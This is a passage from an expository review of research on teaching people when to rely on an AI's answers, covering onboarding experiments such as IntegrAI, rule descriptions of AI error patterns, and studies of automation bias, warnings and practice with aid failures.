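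| Overall F1 | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 when answering themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 when deferring to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions deferred | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

Overall, users taught with selected examples did about as well as untaught users who could see the AI's answers. Mozannar concludes in MIT News that the taught users could simulate the AI's answer as well as if they had seen it. Their results when deferring make this doubtful. The AI alone scored 46.7, so users who deferred at random would score about that on the questions they deferred. The taught users scored 50.7 on those questions, with a margin of error of 4.7 points, so they may have been no better than chance at choosing when to defer.

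Their higher score when answering themselves is not clear evidence that they knew where the AI was weak, either. Users who can't see the AI's answer may keep the questions they find easy and hand the hard ones to the AI. Mozannar and colleagues point out that untaught users might have pressed the button when the AI's answer matched their own, because this took less effort than selecting the answer. Easy questions would then count as deferred, which would raise the untaught group's score for deferring and lower its score for answering alone.

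The untaught group is also an awkward comparison because it saw the AI's answers. The researchers hid them from the taught groups so that those users would have to rely on their mental models. But many decision aids show their answers, and users can often reject a bad one on sight. To isolate the effect of teaching, an experiment would have to show the AI's answers to both groups or to neither. It would also need a practice-only control group, since the taught users had answered nine extra questions with feedback.

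The comparison with the LIME group is fairer in these respects, because both groups practised on nine questions and neither saw the AI's answers during the test. Users taught with selected examples scored 5.3 points higher overall and 10.7 points higher on questions they answered themselves. However, they also saw the contrasting examples and the word lists, so the experiment cannot show whether the selection algorithm itself helped.

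### Knowing the lesson and using it

Because the AI's errors followed topics exactly, the researchers could check whether each user had learned the right lesson, such as that the AI was bad at questions about plants. They read the rules users had written without knowing their test scores. Of the 50 people taught with selected examples, 25 had drawn the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that were about the type of question. One of these users decided that the AI was bad at "comparing media release dates", when it actually failed on films. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In the LIME group, only 14 of the 50 drew the right lessons. Mozannar and colleagues later cited the 50% success rate as a reason to generate descriptions of regions automatically.

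The 25 users who drew the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. This 9.3-point difference is not a reliable measure of the benefit of successful teaching, because the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. Someone who reads carefully is more likely both to spot the pattern and to answer the test questions correctly.

The detailed scores suggest that this explains at least part of the difference. When users answered themselves, those with the right lessons scored 73.9 and the rest scored 60.6. When they deferred to the AI, the scores were closer, at 53.4 and 50.0. If knowing the AI's strengths had caused the whole difference, the gap for deferring should have been larger, since that score depends directly on choosing topics the AI is good at. However, all these figures are imprecise because each set had only 25 people.

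Users who had learned the right rules also seem to have made little use of them. A user who applied them perfectly would defer on all seven questions that the AI got right and earn 46.7 points from those alone. If she got 57% of the other eight right, about the same rate as the LIME group when answering themselves, her total would be about 77. She could not have known all the rules, because two of the 11 topics had no teaching example, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 77 and 62.8.

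MIT News reports that the researchers were puzzled that people did not always follow their own rules, even when the rules were on the screen. Some users may have struggled to match a new question to a topic. Others may have read the passage first, as they would without an AI, and deferred to it only when they got stuck. In either case, the result counts against the fourth premise in the argument for training, that corrected beliefs change decisions.

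### Whether the choice of examples matters

People can learn to predict an AI's mistakes from cases that nobody selected for teaching, if they see enough of them. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), using an early AI that answered questions about images. They picked seven questions by hand, such as "Is it raining?" and "What color is the umbrella?", and paired each with 100 randomly sampled images. Each participant worked on one question, with 50 images for training and 50 for the test.

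One task was to predict whether the AI would answer correctly. Participants with no training were right 62.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 58.3% they would have scored by always predicting success. Those who were told after each training image whether the AI had been right scored about 13 points higher in the test. In another task, participants predicted the AI's exact answer. Feedback raised their accuracy from 21.3% to 51.1%, whereas always guessing the AI's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%. They had learned some of its tendencies, such as usually answering "no" when asked whether it was raining. Showing them the AI's confidence, or the parts of the image that most influenced its answer, did not improve their predictions further.

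These gains in anticipating errors are clearer than any result in the 2021 experiment, but the task was much narrower. Participants saw 50 images with the same question, whereas Mozannar and colleagues gave people one main example for each of nine topics. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also did not ask participants to make decisions with the AI's help, so the study did not measure team accuracy.

Another way to select examples is to simulate the learner with a second AI. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict which of two labels an image classifier would choose. For each image, the researchers looked for four labelled pictures that would lead a simulated learner to the classifier's answer. Participants saw these pictures alongside the image, with maps of the areas that influenced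 the classifier. The study tested this way of choosing examples as help during the task, not as onboarding.

Participants who did not see the examples and maps mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answers they would. They correctly predicted 85.3% of its right answers but only 32.5% of its errors. Participants who saw the examples and maps predicted 44.0% of the errors but only 78.9% of the right answers. Overall accuracy was 55.0% with the examples and maps and 49.8% without them, partly because the researchers had included twice as many errors as right answers. If the two rates stayed the same, the examples and maps would improve predictions only for an AI that was wrong on more than about 36% of cases. With a more accurate AI, people would wrongly doubt more additional right answers than they would spot additional errors. A tutorial that mostly shows mistakes could have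 the same effect, so better error spotting alone does not show that a tutorial works.

### Tutorials about the task

Some tutorials use an AI's examples to improve the user's own skill. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) calls these "model-driven tutorials". It uses the same task as Lai and Tan's earlier experiment, judging whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake. The AI had detected that fake reviews often mention Chicago, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while people who stayed there mention specific places. A tutorial might teach users such patterns.

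In the first of three experiments, each with 480 people, Lai and colleagues compared five tutorials against no training. One listed guidelines from research papers, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives. Three others each showed ten reviews with the ten most important words highlighted. The researchers picked these reviews at random, by an algorithm that covers as many important words as possible, or by one that also repeats important words at intervals. The fifth combined the guidelines with examples from the last algorithm. Participants then judged 20 new reviews without the AI's help.

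People who had taken a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, while the AI was right on 86.3% of reviews. The tutorials did not differ significantly from each other. Only the guidelines and the random examples were significantly better than no training, so the selection algorithms showed no advantage. This shows that an algorithm can select well by its own measure without helping people learn more. It does not refute the approach of Mozannar and colleagues, because Lai and colleagues chose examples to cover the AI's patterns, not to correct decisions about when to defer.

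People liked the tutorials more than the results justified. About 74% of those who took one in the first experiment said it was useful, as did 90% of those given both guidelines and examples. In interviews with 16 students, all 12 who had studied selected examples said they were confused about why the highlighted words suggested a genuine or fake review, and some simply memorised words.

Training did help when people also saw coloured highlights during the task showing which words suggested a fake review. In the third experiment, people with training were significantly more accurate than people without it, though still right only about 70% of the time at best. They also did better with highlights from a simple model than from BERT, an early language model, even though BERT was more accurate (90.9% compared with 86.3%).

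These tutorials contained almost nothing about when the AI was wrong, and all ten teaching examples were ones it had classified correctly. Lai and colleagues suggest that tutorials should cover an AI's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

Learning the task from an AI could make it harder to catch the AI's errors. A user who has learned to suspect reviews that mention Chicago may misjudge the same genuine reviews as the AI. She would be more accurate alone, but her mistakes would overlap more with the AI's, so she would be less able to correct it. The experiments did not test for this, which would require comparing trained and untrained users on the reviews that the AI gets wrong.

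## Teaching rules about where the AI is reliable

In 2021, Mozannar and colleagues taught 50 people with selected examples, but only half could put the right lessons into words. Onboarding can also state the lesson outright, for example "ignore the AI on photographs of empty highways at night", so that users don't have to work out the pattern themselves. But someone must first find a rule that is true of the AI, word it so that people apply it to the right cases, and check that following it will improve their decisions.

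In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues published IntegrAI, an algorithm that finds such rules and words them automatically. Each rule describes a region where the user should either use the AI's answer or ignore it.

### How IntegrAI works

The algorithm starts from what people do without teaching. In one task, 25 people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, first alone and then with the AI's help. The team recorded their answers and whether they pressed a button to use the AI's answer. This produced 400 images with both a human answer and a record of reliance. The team then trained a statistical model on these images to estimate what people would do on thousands of others. Most of the habits that IntegrAI is meant to correct are therefore estimates based on a small group.

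Next, the algorithm converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The team used CLIP, a model that gives matching images and phrases similar embeddings, so that nearby images are likely to share a description. A region has a centre, a radius and weights that set how much each number counts towards distance. The AI's answer is part of the list, so a region could consist of night-time images in which the AI reports no traffic light.

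A region is worth teaching if people's habits lose accuracy there. IntegrAI measures this by the gain of a region N:

G(N) = Σ [ℓ(yᵢ, habitᵢ) − ℓ(yᵢ, ruleᵢ)], summed over every case i in N.

Here yᵢ is the correct answer, habitᵢ is the answer the user would give if she kept her old habits, and ruleᵢ is the answer she would give if she followed the rule. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the gain is the number of mistakes under the old habits minus the number under the rule.

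Suppose a region contains ten photographs of empty highways at night. Users follow the AI on six, and it is wrong on four of those six. They answer the other four correctly on their own, so they make four mistakes. If they would make only one mistake by ignoring the AI on all ten, the rule "ignore the AI here" has a gain of three.

A large gain is not enough, because the region also has to make a good lesson. With n cases in the whole collection, IntegrAI sets three limits:

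- **Size:** β₁n ≤ |N| ≤ β₂n, so the region is neither too rare to matter nor too broad to mean anything.
- **Consistency:** the same action is best on at least a share α of the cases in N.
- **Minimum gain:** G(N) ≥ δ.

In one test of the algorithm, the team required each region to contain between 1% and 20% of the cases, have the same best action for at least 80% of its cases, and produce a gain of at least two. The highway region would meet the 80% requirement, since using the AI is the better choice on only 10% of its images.

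Like the 2021 algorithm, IntegrAI chooses lessons greedily, one at a time. At each step it finds the best region to label "use the AI" and the best region to label "ignore the AI", then keeps the one with the larger gain. Where regions overlap, the majority label applies.

Mozannar and colleagues tested IntegrAI on simulated users before teaching real people. One simulated user, who was right on a random 80% of road images, reached 82.2% accuracy by following ten of IntegrAI's rules perfectly, compared with about 81% using the rules of three rival methods. In another test, the team planted regions where a simulated AI or person was unusually good or bad and checked whether IntegrAI could recover them. On a scale where 0 is no better than random grouping and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.17 on exam questions but only 0.02 on road images. Its rules can therefore improve decisions slightly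 without matching the categories a person would use to describe the AI's strengths.

The regions are sets of numbers, so a language model describes them in words. For each region, the model receives captions of 15 random images from inside and five from outside, and writes a sentence that distinguishes the two groups. The algorithm then looks for two counterexamples, the outside image that fits the sentence best and the inside image that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples, and the model writes a new sentence.

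The first description of a region of highways at night without cars included the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of cars, because captions describe only what is present. After two rounds of counterexamples, including a city street at night with many cars, the description specified an uncongested highway. The examples from outside the region seem to matter more than the repetition. When the team asked for descriptions of images that all contained an apple, a version without outside examples produced "fruit", while the full method produced "apple". Across 73 kinds of object, up to ten rounds of counterexamples improved the descriptions only slightly.

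Users read the human-AI card and then take one lesson for each region. Each lesson begins with a random case on which the rule gives the right advice. The user answers with the AI's output on screen, then learns whether she and the AI were right. Next, she reads that the case belongs to a larger region and sees the rule, the accuracy of people and of the AI there, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, she repeats the lessons whose cases she got wrong.

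### Results on road images and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested these lessons on the road images and on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For MMLU, the AI was the now outdated GPT-3.5, and the team chose 14 subjects, including five on which it did much better than its average and five on which it did much worse. Users took ten lessons on road images or seven on MMLU. For each arrangement in the table, about 50 people each judged 20 images or answered 15 questions. The reliance columns show the share of cases in which people pressed the button to use the AI's answer.

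| | Road images: accuracy | Road images: reliance | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |
| With a weaker version of the lessons | 80.4% | 24.4% | not tested | not tested |
| With live recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% |
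| With lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 34.5% |

On road images, the lessons raised team accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Users who had taken them were also faster, averaging 5.9 seconds per image compared with 7.8. They did better than the AI alone and probably better than people alone, though the margin of error on that 4.1-point difference is about as large as the difference itself.

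The rules may explain little of the 5.4-point gain. The weaker version of the lessons kept the practice cases and feedback but left out the rules, descriptions and galleries, and it took its cases from regions found by a different algorithm. People who had this version scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the baseline of 77.2%, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task does not explain the gain. But that conclusion depends on the 2.2-point difference between the two versions, which could be chance because its margin of error is about 3.7 points either way. The rest of the gain, more than half, appeared without any rules.

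The wording of the road-image rules is another reason for doubt. One region's description was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Most of the other nine are nearly as vague. Users may have learned more from the galleries and accuracy figures than from the words. According to a summary the team produced with a language model, users who took the lessons were more likely to mention cues such as road type or the presence of cars when asked afterwards how they had decided. This is weak evidence that some people learned something specific.

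The MMLU rules were much clearer. Most named a recognisable subject, such as sociology, logical fallacies or questions involving calculation. Yet accuracy was 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. If the content of the rules had produced the gain on road images, one would expect the clearer rules to help at least as much.

However, the MMLU result does not rule out a benefit. Its margin of error is about 4.7 points either way, so the lessons could have raised accuracy by as much as four points. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons might not have helped because GPT-3.5 was so much better than the users, and because its explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which already warned people when to doubt it.

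### Showing a rule on the cases it applies to

Users can forget a rule or fail to notice that a case falls under it. Live recommendations should solve both problems. When a test case fell in one of IntegrAI's regions, the screen showed the region's description and the advice to use or ignore the AI.

Adding recommendations to the lessons did not help. On road images, people who had taken the lessons scored 79.9% with recommendations and 82.6% without, and those with recommendations spent 1.7 seconds longer on each image. They also used the AI's answer on two-thirds of the images, compared with a quarter for people who had only the lessons, which may explain why their accuracy was so close to the AI's own 79.0%. People who had recommendations but no lessons scored 81.4%, not significantly above the 77.2% of people with neither. On MMLU, recommendations without lessons seemed to do harm. Accuracy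 was about five points lower, though the drop was not significant after correction (p = 0.101), and each question took six seconds longer.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate on a set of visual puzzles. It found no statistical evidence that also showing explanations, heatmaps or the AI's predicted probabilities during the task improved accuracy further.

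Two experiments that gave people a plain accuracy figure had better results. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) wrote descriptions of the AI's behaviour by hand and showed each one only on the cases it applied to. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. On each task, one group worked alone, one used an AI after reading that it was 90% accurate, and one used the same AI with behaviour descriptions.

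The AI was a mock-up, which let the researchers choose its errors. Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. For reviews, the weak groups were those under 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. A description might state that the AI was 20% accurate on this type of case, or that it confused these two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

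People with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without the AI on reviews, by 6 to 22 percentage points, and on birds, by up to 16. But they were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without descriptions, the comparison that isolates the effect of the descriptions. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. On satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, and neither the AI nor the descriptions made a significant difference.

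The descriptions clearly helped with woodpeckers. The AI's wrong answers had misled people who could tell the two species apart on their own, and the descriptions restored their accuracy. On reviews, however, the descriptions did not improve people's performance on the groups where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Yet a review is either genuine or fake, so a user who took the descriptions literally could have reversed the AI's answer on all ten weak cases and been right on seven, while the AI was right on three. Telling people how often the AI fails doesn't seem to be enough to make them act on that information, even when the right action follows by simple logic.

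People given the descriptions also tended to rely on the AI more on ordinary cases. The researchers suggest that an AI looks more dependable elsewhere when its errors are confined to known groups. The added reliance helped in this study because the AI was right on 95% of the ordinary cases. It would do harm if the descriptions covered only some of the AI's weak spots and users assumed the AI was reliable everywhere else. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a study in which people debugged an AI, raises the opposite concern that users shown an AI's weaknesses may anchor on them and rely on the AI too little.

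Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, replaced the handwritten descriptions with automatically generated ones. Their AI was right 80% of the time when predicting whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to group people by how often the AI was right about them. The full tree had 517 nodes, too many to show users, so they saw only the AI's "accuracy for similar individuals" next to each prediction and not the rules used to form the groups.

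The 272 participants each judged 40 people after ten practice cases. The group without the AI was right 78.0% of the time, and the group that saw only the AI's answer was right 79.0% of the time. This rose to 81.5% for the group that also saw the AI's accuracy on similar people, and 82.5% for the group that saw its confidence instead. The last two groups did significantly better than the group without the AI, but the study did not establish that they did better than the group that saw only the AI's answer.

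Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that the figure was low on four and misleadingly high on the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who saw a low figure had about 45% lower odds of accepting the error, while those who saw a misleading figure had almost 90% higher odds. People paid attention to the figure, so its usefulness depended on how well it separated the AI's errors from its successes. The tree could tell right predictions from wrong ones only 66% of the time.

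### Whether there are patterns worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues (December 2025) considered three possible reasons why the MMLU lessons had failed. GPT-3.5's errors might not have formed patterns, IntegrAI might have described the patterns badly, or team accuracy might have been the wrong measure of success.

To look for patterns, they used coverage and the error ratio, which the first section described in words. Let W be the set of cases the AI gets wrong, C the set it gets right, and P the set of cases that fit a pattern. Then

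coverage = |P ∩ W| / |W|, and error ratio = |P ∩ W| / |P ∩ C|.

For example, an AI answers 1,000 maths questions and gets 200 wrong. Three patterns in its errors might look like this:

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 130 | 370 | 65% | 0.35 |
| Questions with fractions | 40 | 60 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Dividing one mixed number by another | 9 | 1 | 4.5% | 9 |

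A warning about word problems would cover most of the AI's errors, but the AI gets nearly three-quarters of word problems right, so a user who stopped relying on it for all of them would lose many correct answers. A warning about mixed numbers would almost always be correct but would rarely be needed. A warning about fractions would be a compromise between the two. Stringham and colleagues use an error ratio of 0.5 as their threshold, which means that the AI is wrong in one case out of three. They stress that the threshold should depend on the stakes, and that a lower one may suit medical diagnosis.

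The researchers used labels that people had already attached to the questions instead of searching for patterns from scratch. They found many patterns for GPT-3.5. In the mathematical part of MMLU, all five subjects passed the threshold, which amounts to a single rule not to use GPT-3.5 for maths. Two health subjects also passed, and together they accounted for 36.7% of the errors in the health part.

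The team also examined MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems labelled by the skill they require. GPT-3.5 had five patterns that passed the threshold, covering 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model though now also several generations old, had one, covering 11.2%, so a user who learned it perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine-tenths of the model's errors. The researchers left out one skill on which accuracy was 0%, because its error ratio would have been far larger than the others, so the counts may omit the easiest pattern to teach. The comparison covers only one dataset, and a newer model may have clear patterns on harder tasks. But it illustrates how, as an AI improves at a task, its remaining errors may be too few or too scattered for this kind of onboarding to sum up in a handful of rules.

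### Whether an algorithm can find them

GPT-3.5 did have teachable patterns, so Stringham and colleagues next tested whether automatic methods could recover them. They compared IntegrAI with three alternatives. The simplest, Direct, gives a language model all the questions the AI got wrong and asks what they have in common. D5 has a language model contrast the wrong answers with the right ones. Mapper graphs group similar questions by the shape of the embedding space before describing each group.

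Another language model rated how closely each description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Each known pattern received the score of its best match, and the researchers averaged these scores. A human judge who rated the Direct results gave almost the same scores.

| Method | GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (one pattern) | GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS (five) | GPT-3.5, MMLU maths (five) | GPT-3.5, MMLU health (two) |
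|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper graphs | – | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions that scored 4 were usually detailed enough to teach, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. For abstract algebra, an IntegrAI description that scored 3 mentioned complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which could apply to most of mathematics. IntegrAI never averaged above 3.25 on any model or dataset. Direct did better overall but was unreliable, and it was worse at describing GPT-4o's single pattern than GPT-3.5's five. Also giving the methods the AI's written reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others.

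These scores also don't penalize false alarms, where a method describes a weakness that the AI doesn't have. A user who learned such a rule would reject good answers.

Stringham and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions may explain why the MMLU lessons failed. This is plausible for IntegrAI in general but doesn't fit the MMLU study well. Mozannar and colleagues had given the algorithm the subject of each question in that study, and most of the resulting descriptions named a subject clearly. Stringham and colleagues later taught the same descriptions to a new group of people and reported a large benefit. If the descriptions were good enough to teach in 2025, their quality can't be the main reason they failed to help in 2023.

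### Whether people learn the rules

The new study measured how well people anticipated the AI's errors, not how accurate the human-AI team was. Twenty people read 20 multiple-choice questions, which they didn't have to answer, and decided for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the rules from the 2023 study, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people improved. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), conventionally a large effect, and would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.0009).

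It is less certain that the rules caused the gain. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of seeing the questions twice and having an hour to think about what language models find difficult. A control group that practiced without the rules would have settled this. The participants were also unusual. After a pilot with six crowd workers produced careless or confused answers, the researchers recruited doctoral students in their own field and those students' friends. The gain was larger for people without graduate-level training in computer science (20 percentage points compared with 11), so this sample may have understated the benefit. But the crowd workers' confusion suggests that the lessons would be harder to teach to the public.

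A more serious problem is that the scores may reflect how well people applied the rules rather than how well they predicted the AI's actual mistakes. According to the paper's description of the test screen, an answer counted as correct if it was the right option based on the onboarding. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the rules, and the correct answer to these was apparently "uncertain". People scored 0% on these five before the lessons, as expected, since they could not know which questions fell outside rules they had not yet seen. Afterwards they scored 63%. If all 20 questions counted equally, these five alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points, as much as the whole improvement the study reports.

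Results by subject give a better idea of what people learned:

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Scores rose in ten subjects, nine of which the rules mentioned by name. Scores fell in four subjects that the rules did not mention, probably because people stretched a rule to cover them. After learning that the AI did well on sociology, for example, people expected it to fail on only three of the questions about moral scenarios, down from 16 before the lessons. They also seem to have applied a warning about calculations to machine learning and statistics. Elementary mathematics and machine learning both involve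 numbers, but the AI could be good at only one of them.

Like an example, a rule in words leaves the user to decide where the region ends. Stringham and colleagues found the largest losses just outside the rules, so a lesson on sociology should also specify what it doesn't cover. IntegrAI uses near misses to refine its descriptions, but the user sees only the finished sentence. The 2021 method showed users a contrasting case from just outside each region, which might have prevented some of these mistakes.

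### When a true rule lowers accuracy

People may also learn a rule, apply it to the right cases and still make worse decisions. In the two-type example from the first section, type B, on which the AI is right 60% of the time, passes the test for a pattern worth teaching. Ignoring the AI on type B cases raises a user's overall accuracy from 75% to 82.5% if she is right on 75% of them herself, but lowers it to 72.5% if she is right on only 55%. The rule is true in both situations, and she would anticipate the AI's errors equally well.

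For a user who would otherwise follow the AI everywhere, a rule to ignore it in one region changes team accuracy by

(share of cases in the region) × (her accuracy there − the AI's accuracy there).

In the example, that is 0.5 × (55% − 60%), or −2.5 percentage points. The AI's error ratio alone doesn't determine the sign of this change, because the sign also depends on the person's accuracy. An AI with an error ratio of r is right on 1/(1 + r) of the cases in a region, so a person who is right on a share p of them should ignore it only if r is greater than (1 − p)/p. This threshold is 0.33 for a person with 75% accuracy and 0.82 for a person with 55% accuracy. Type B's error ratio is 0.67, so the first person should ignore the AI on those cases and the second should not.

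On the MMLU questions, people working alone were right 52.8% of the time, which gives a threshold of 0.89. A subject on which GPT-3.5 was right 60% of the time would warrant a warning under the threshold of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used. But if that subject made up a fifth of the questions, ignoring the AI on all of them would lower an average user's overall accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. On the road images, people were right 78.5% of the time, so the threshold was 0.27, and ignoring the AI could improve accuracy even where it was right on three-quarters of the images.

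These figures are averages, and a user may be well above 52.8% in a subject she has studied. IntegrAI partly allows for this because its gain counts the person's mistakes as well as the AI's, so its rules should not lead people to ignore the AI where they would do worse than the AI. But it estimates their accuracy from a group of earlier users, so its advice can be wrong for someone much better or worse than that group. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adapting the rules to each user from a few of her own answers.

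The accuracy gap between people and AI could explain why lessons helped on road images but not on MMLU. When the two are about equally accurate overall, the person is likely to be better in many regions. When the AI leads by 20 points, the person will be better in few, and untrained users who accept most of the AI's answers already get most of the benefit. Stringham and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that users had learned when to doubt GPT-3.5 but couldn't answer the questions themselves. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Mozannar and colleagues did not measure whether users could anticipate the AI's errors, and Stringham and colleagues did not ask people to answer the questions. A proper test would measure how well the same people anticipate errors and how well they answer questions alone in each subject.

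A warning about where the AI is weak can also be useful to someone who can't do better than the AI, if she can get help elsewhere. If the user in the example could send her type B cases to a colleague who is right on 80% of them, the warning would let her raise her accuracy to 85%, however poor her own judgement of type B. Lessons that present only two choices, using the AI or ignoring it, leave out this option.

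## Letting users practise on the AI's mistakes

Besides giving users rules that describe an AI's weaknesses, onboarding can let them experience its mistakes before any real decision depends on it. Researchers often combine such practice with two simpler measures, which makes it hard to tell which of the three worked. One is a warning that the AI can fail, like the notice below a chatbot's answers. The other is teaching people to check, for example by telling a radiologist to look again at any area the AI has marked before she accepts its reading.

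A warning can correct users' beliefs only if they overestimated the AI's reliability. Practice has to include the kinds of mistakes users will meet later. To check the AI's output, users need something to check it against, such as an instrument or their own skill.

### Warnings and instructions to check

The oldest experiments come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and deal with cockpits and industrial plants. Researchers in this field distinguish two forms of over-reliance. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation, and an omission error by overlooking a problem because the aid raised no alarm. A radiologist makes an omission error if the AI marks nothing on a scan and she misses a tumour she would have found alone.

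*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students operated a simple flight simulator, alone or in pairs. They steered with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A monitoring aid announced these events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Everyone knew beforehand that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

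One group was told they could check the aid against the instruments, and another that they must. A third group also had to check, but first heard an explanation of both types of error and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who were only told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six and did not differ significantly between the types of instruction. Neither a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages reduced either type of error. The experiment later appeared in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

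Explaining the errors cut commission errors by about a third, although people still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Omission errors did not fall, perhaps because when the aid stays silent, the user has no instruction to check and has to keep watching the gauges while she steers.

The students' mistakes did not come from overestimating the aid. In a companion experiment with the same simulator, people with the aid estimated that about 82% of its directions were right, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong ones. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that this kind of bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is too pessimistic if it means instructions have no effect, since Skitka found that the right explanation reduced one of the two errors, though no instruction came close to eliminating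 either.

All of Skitka's groups were warned, so the experiment could not test the effect of the warning itself. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) compared people who were warned with people who were not. Participants classified invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased by judging whether most cells were dark or light. The AI gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 samples, and those 10 all had the same narrow majority.

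In the first experiment, with 175 students, people who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of these samples, compared with 20% for people who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for people who had read neither. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically reliable, and only in the later trials with the AI. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the error rate from about 30% to 17%.

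The third experiment, with 243 people, used the same general warning, which had almost no effect while people had the AI's advice. Warned people misclassified 32% of the samples and unwarned people 35%, compared with 4% for people who never had the advice. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it kept making its mistake, on 15% of these samples if they had been warned and 24% if they had not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people avoid adopting the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had advice. But the evidence is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

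A warning about system errors can make people check more. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had read about possible errors looked more closely at the applicants' information, while those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this correlation does not show that the warning improved choices.

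### Failures during training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures adds anything to a warning. They recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students had learned to diagnose faults by hand in an earlier session, and could check the aid's output against tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

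The students then trained with the aid on ten faults. All of them were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid detected all ten faults. For the other half, it missed two, and the experimenter gave these students feedback on which faults they had detected.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. At the first miss, 80% of the students who had only received a warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The second group had also looked up readings more often while no alarm was showing, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

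By the second miss the two groups were about equal, at 22% and 18%. The warned students seem to have learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. The benefit of the training was that the first failure happened when it did no harm, whereas in a hospital it might be a missed tumour.

Practice with faults the aid had missed did not help students catch its wrong diagnosis at the end. About 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who caught the mistake had examined 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who did not. A fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed and followed the aid anyway. Training therefore has to teach people what to do when a check contradicts the aid, as well as how to check.

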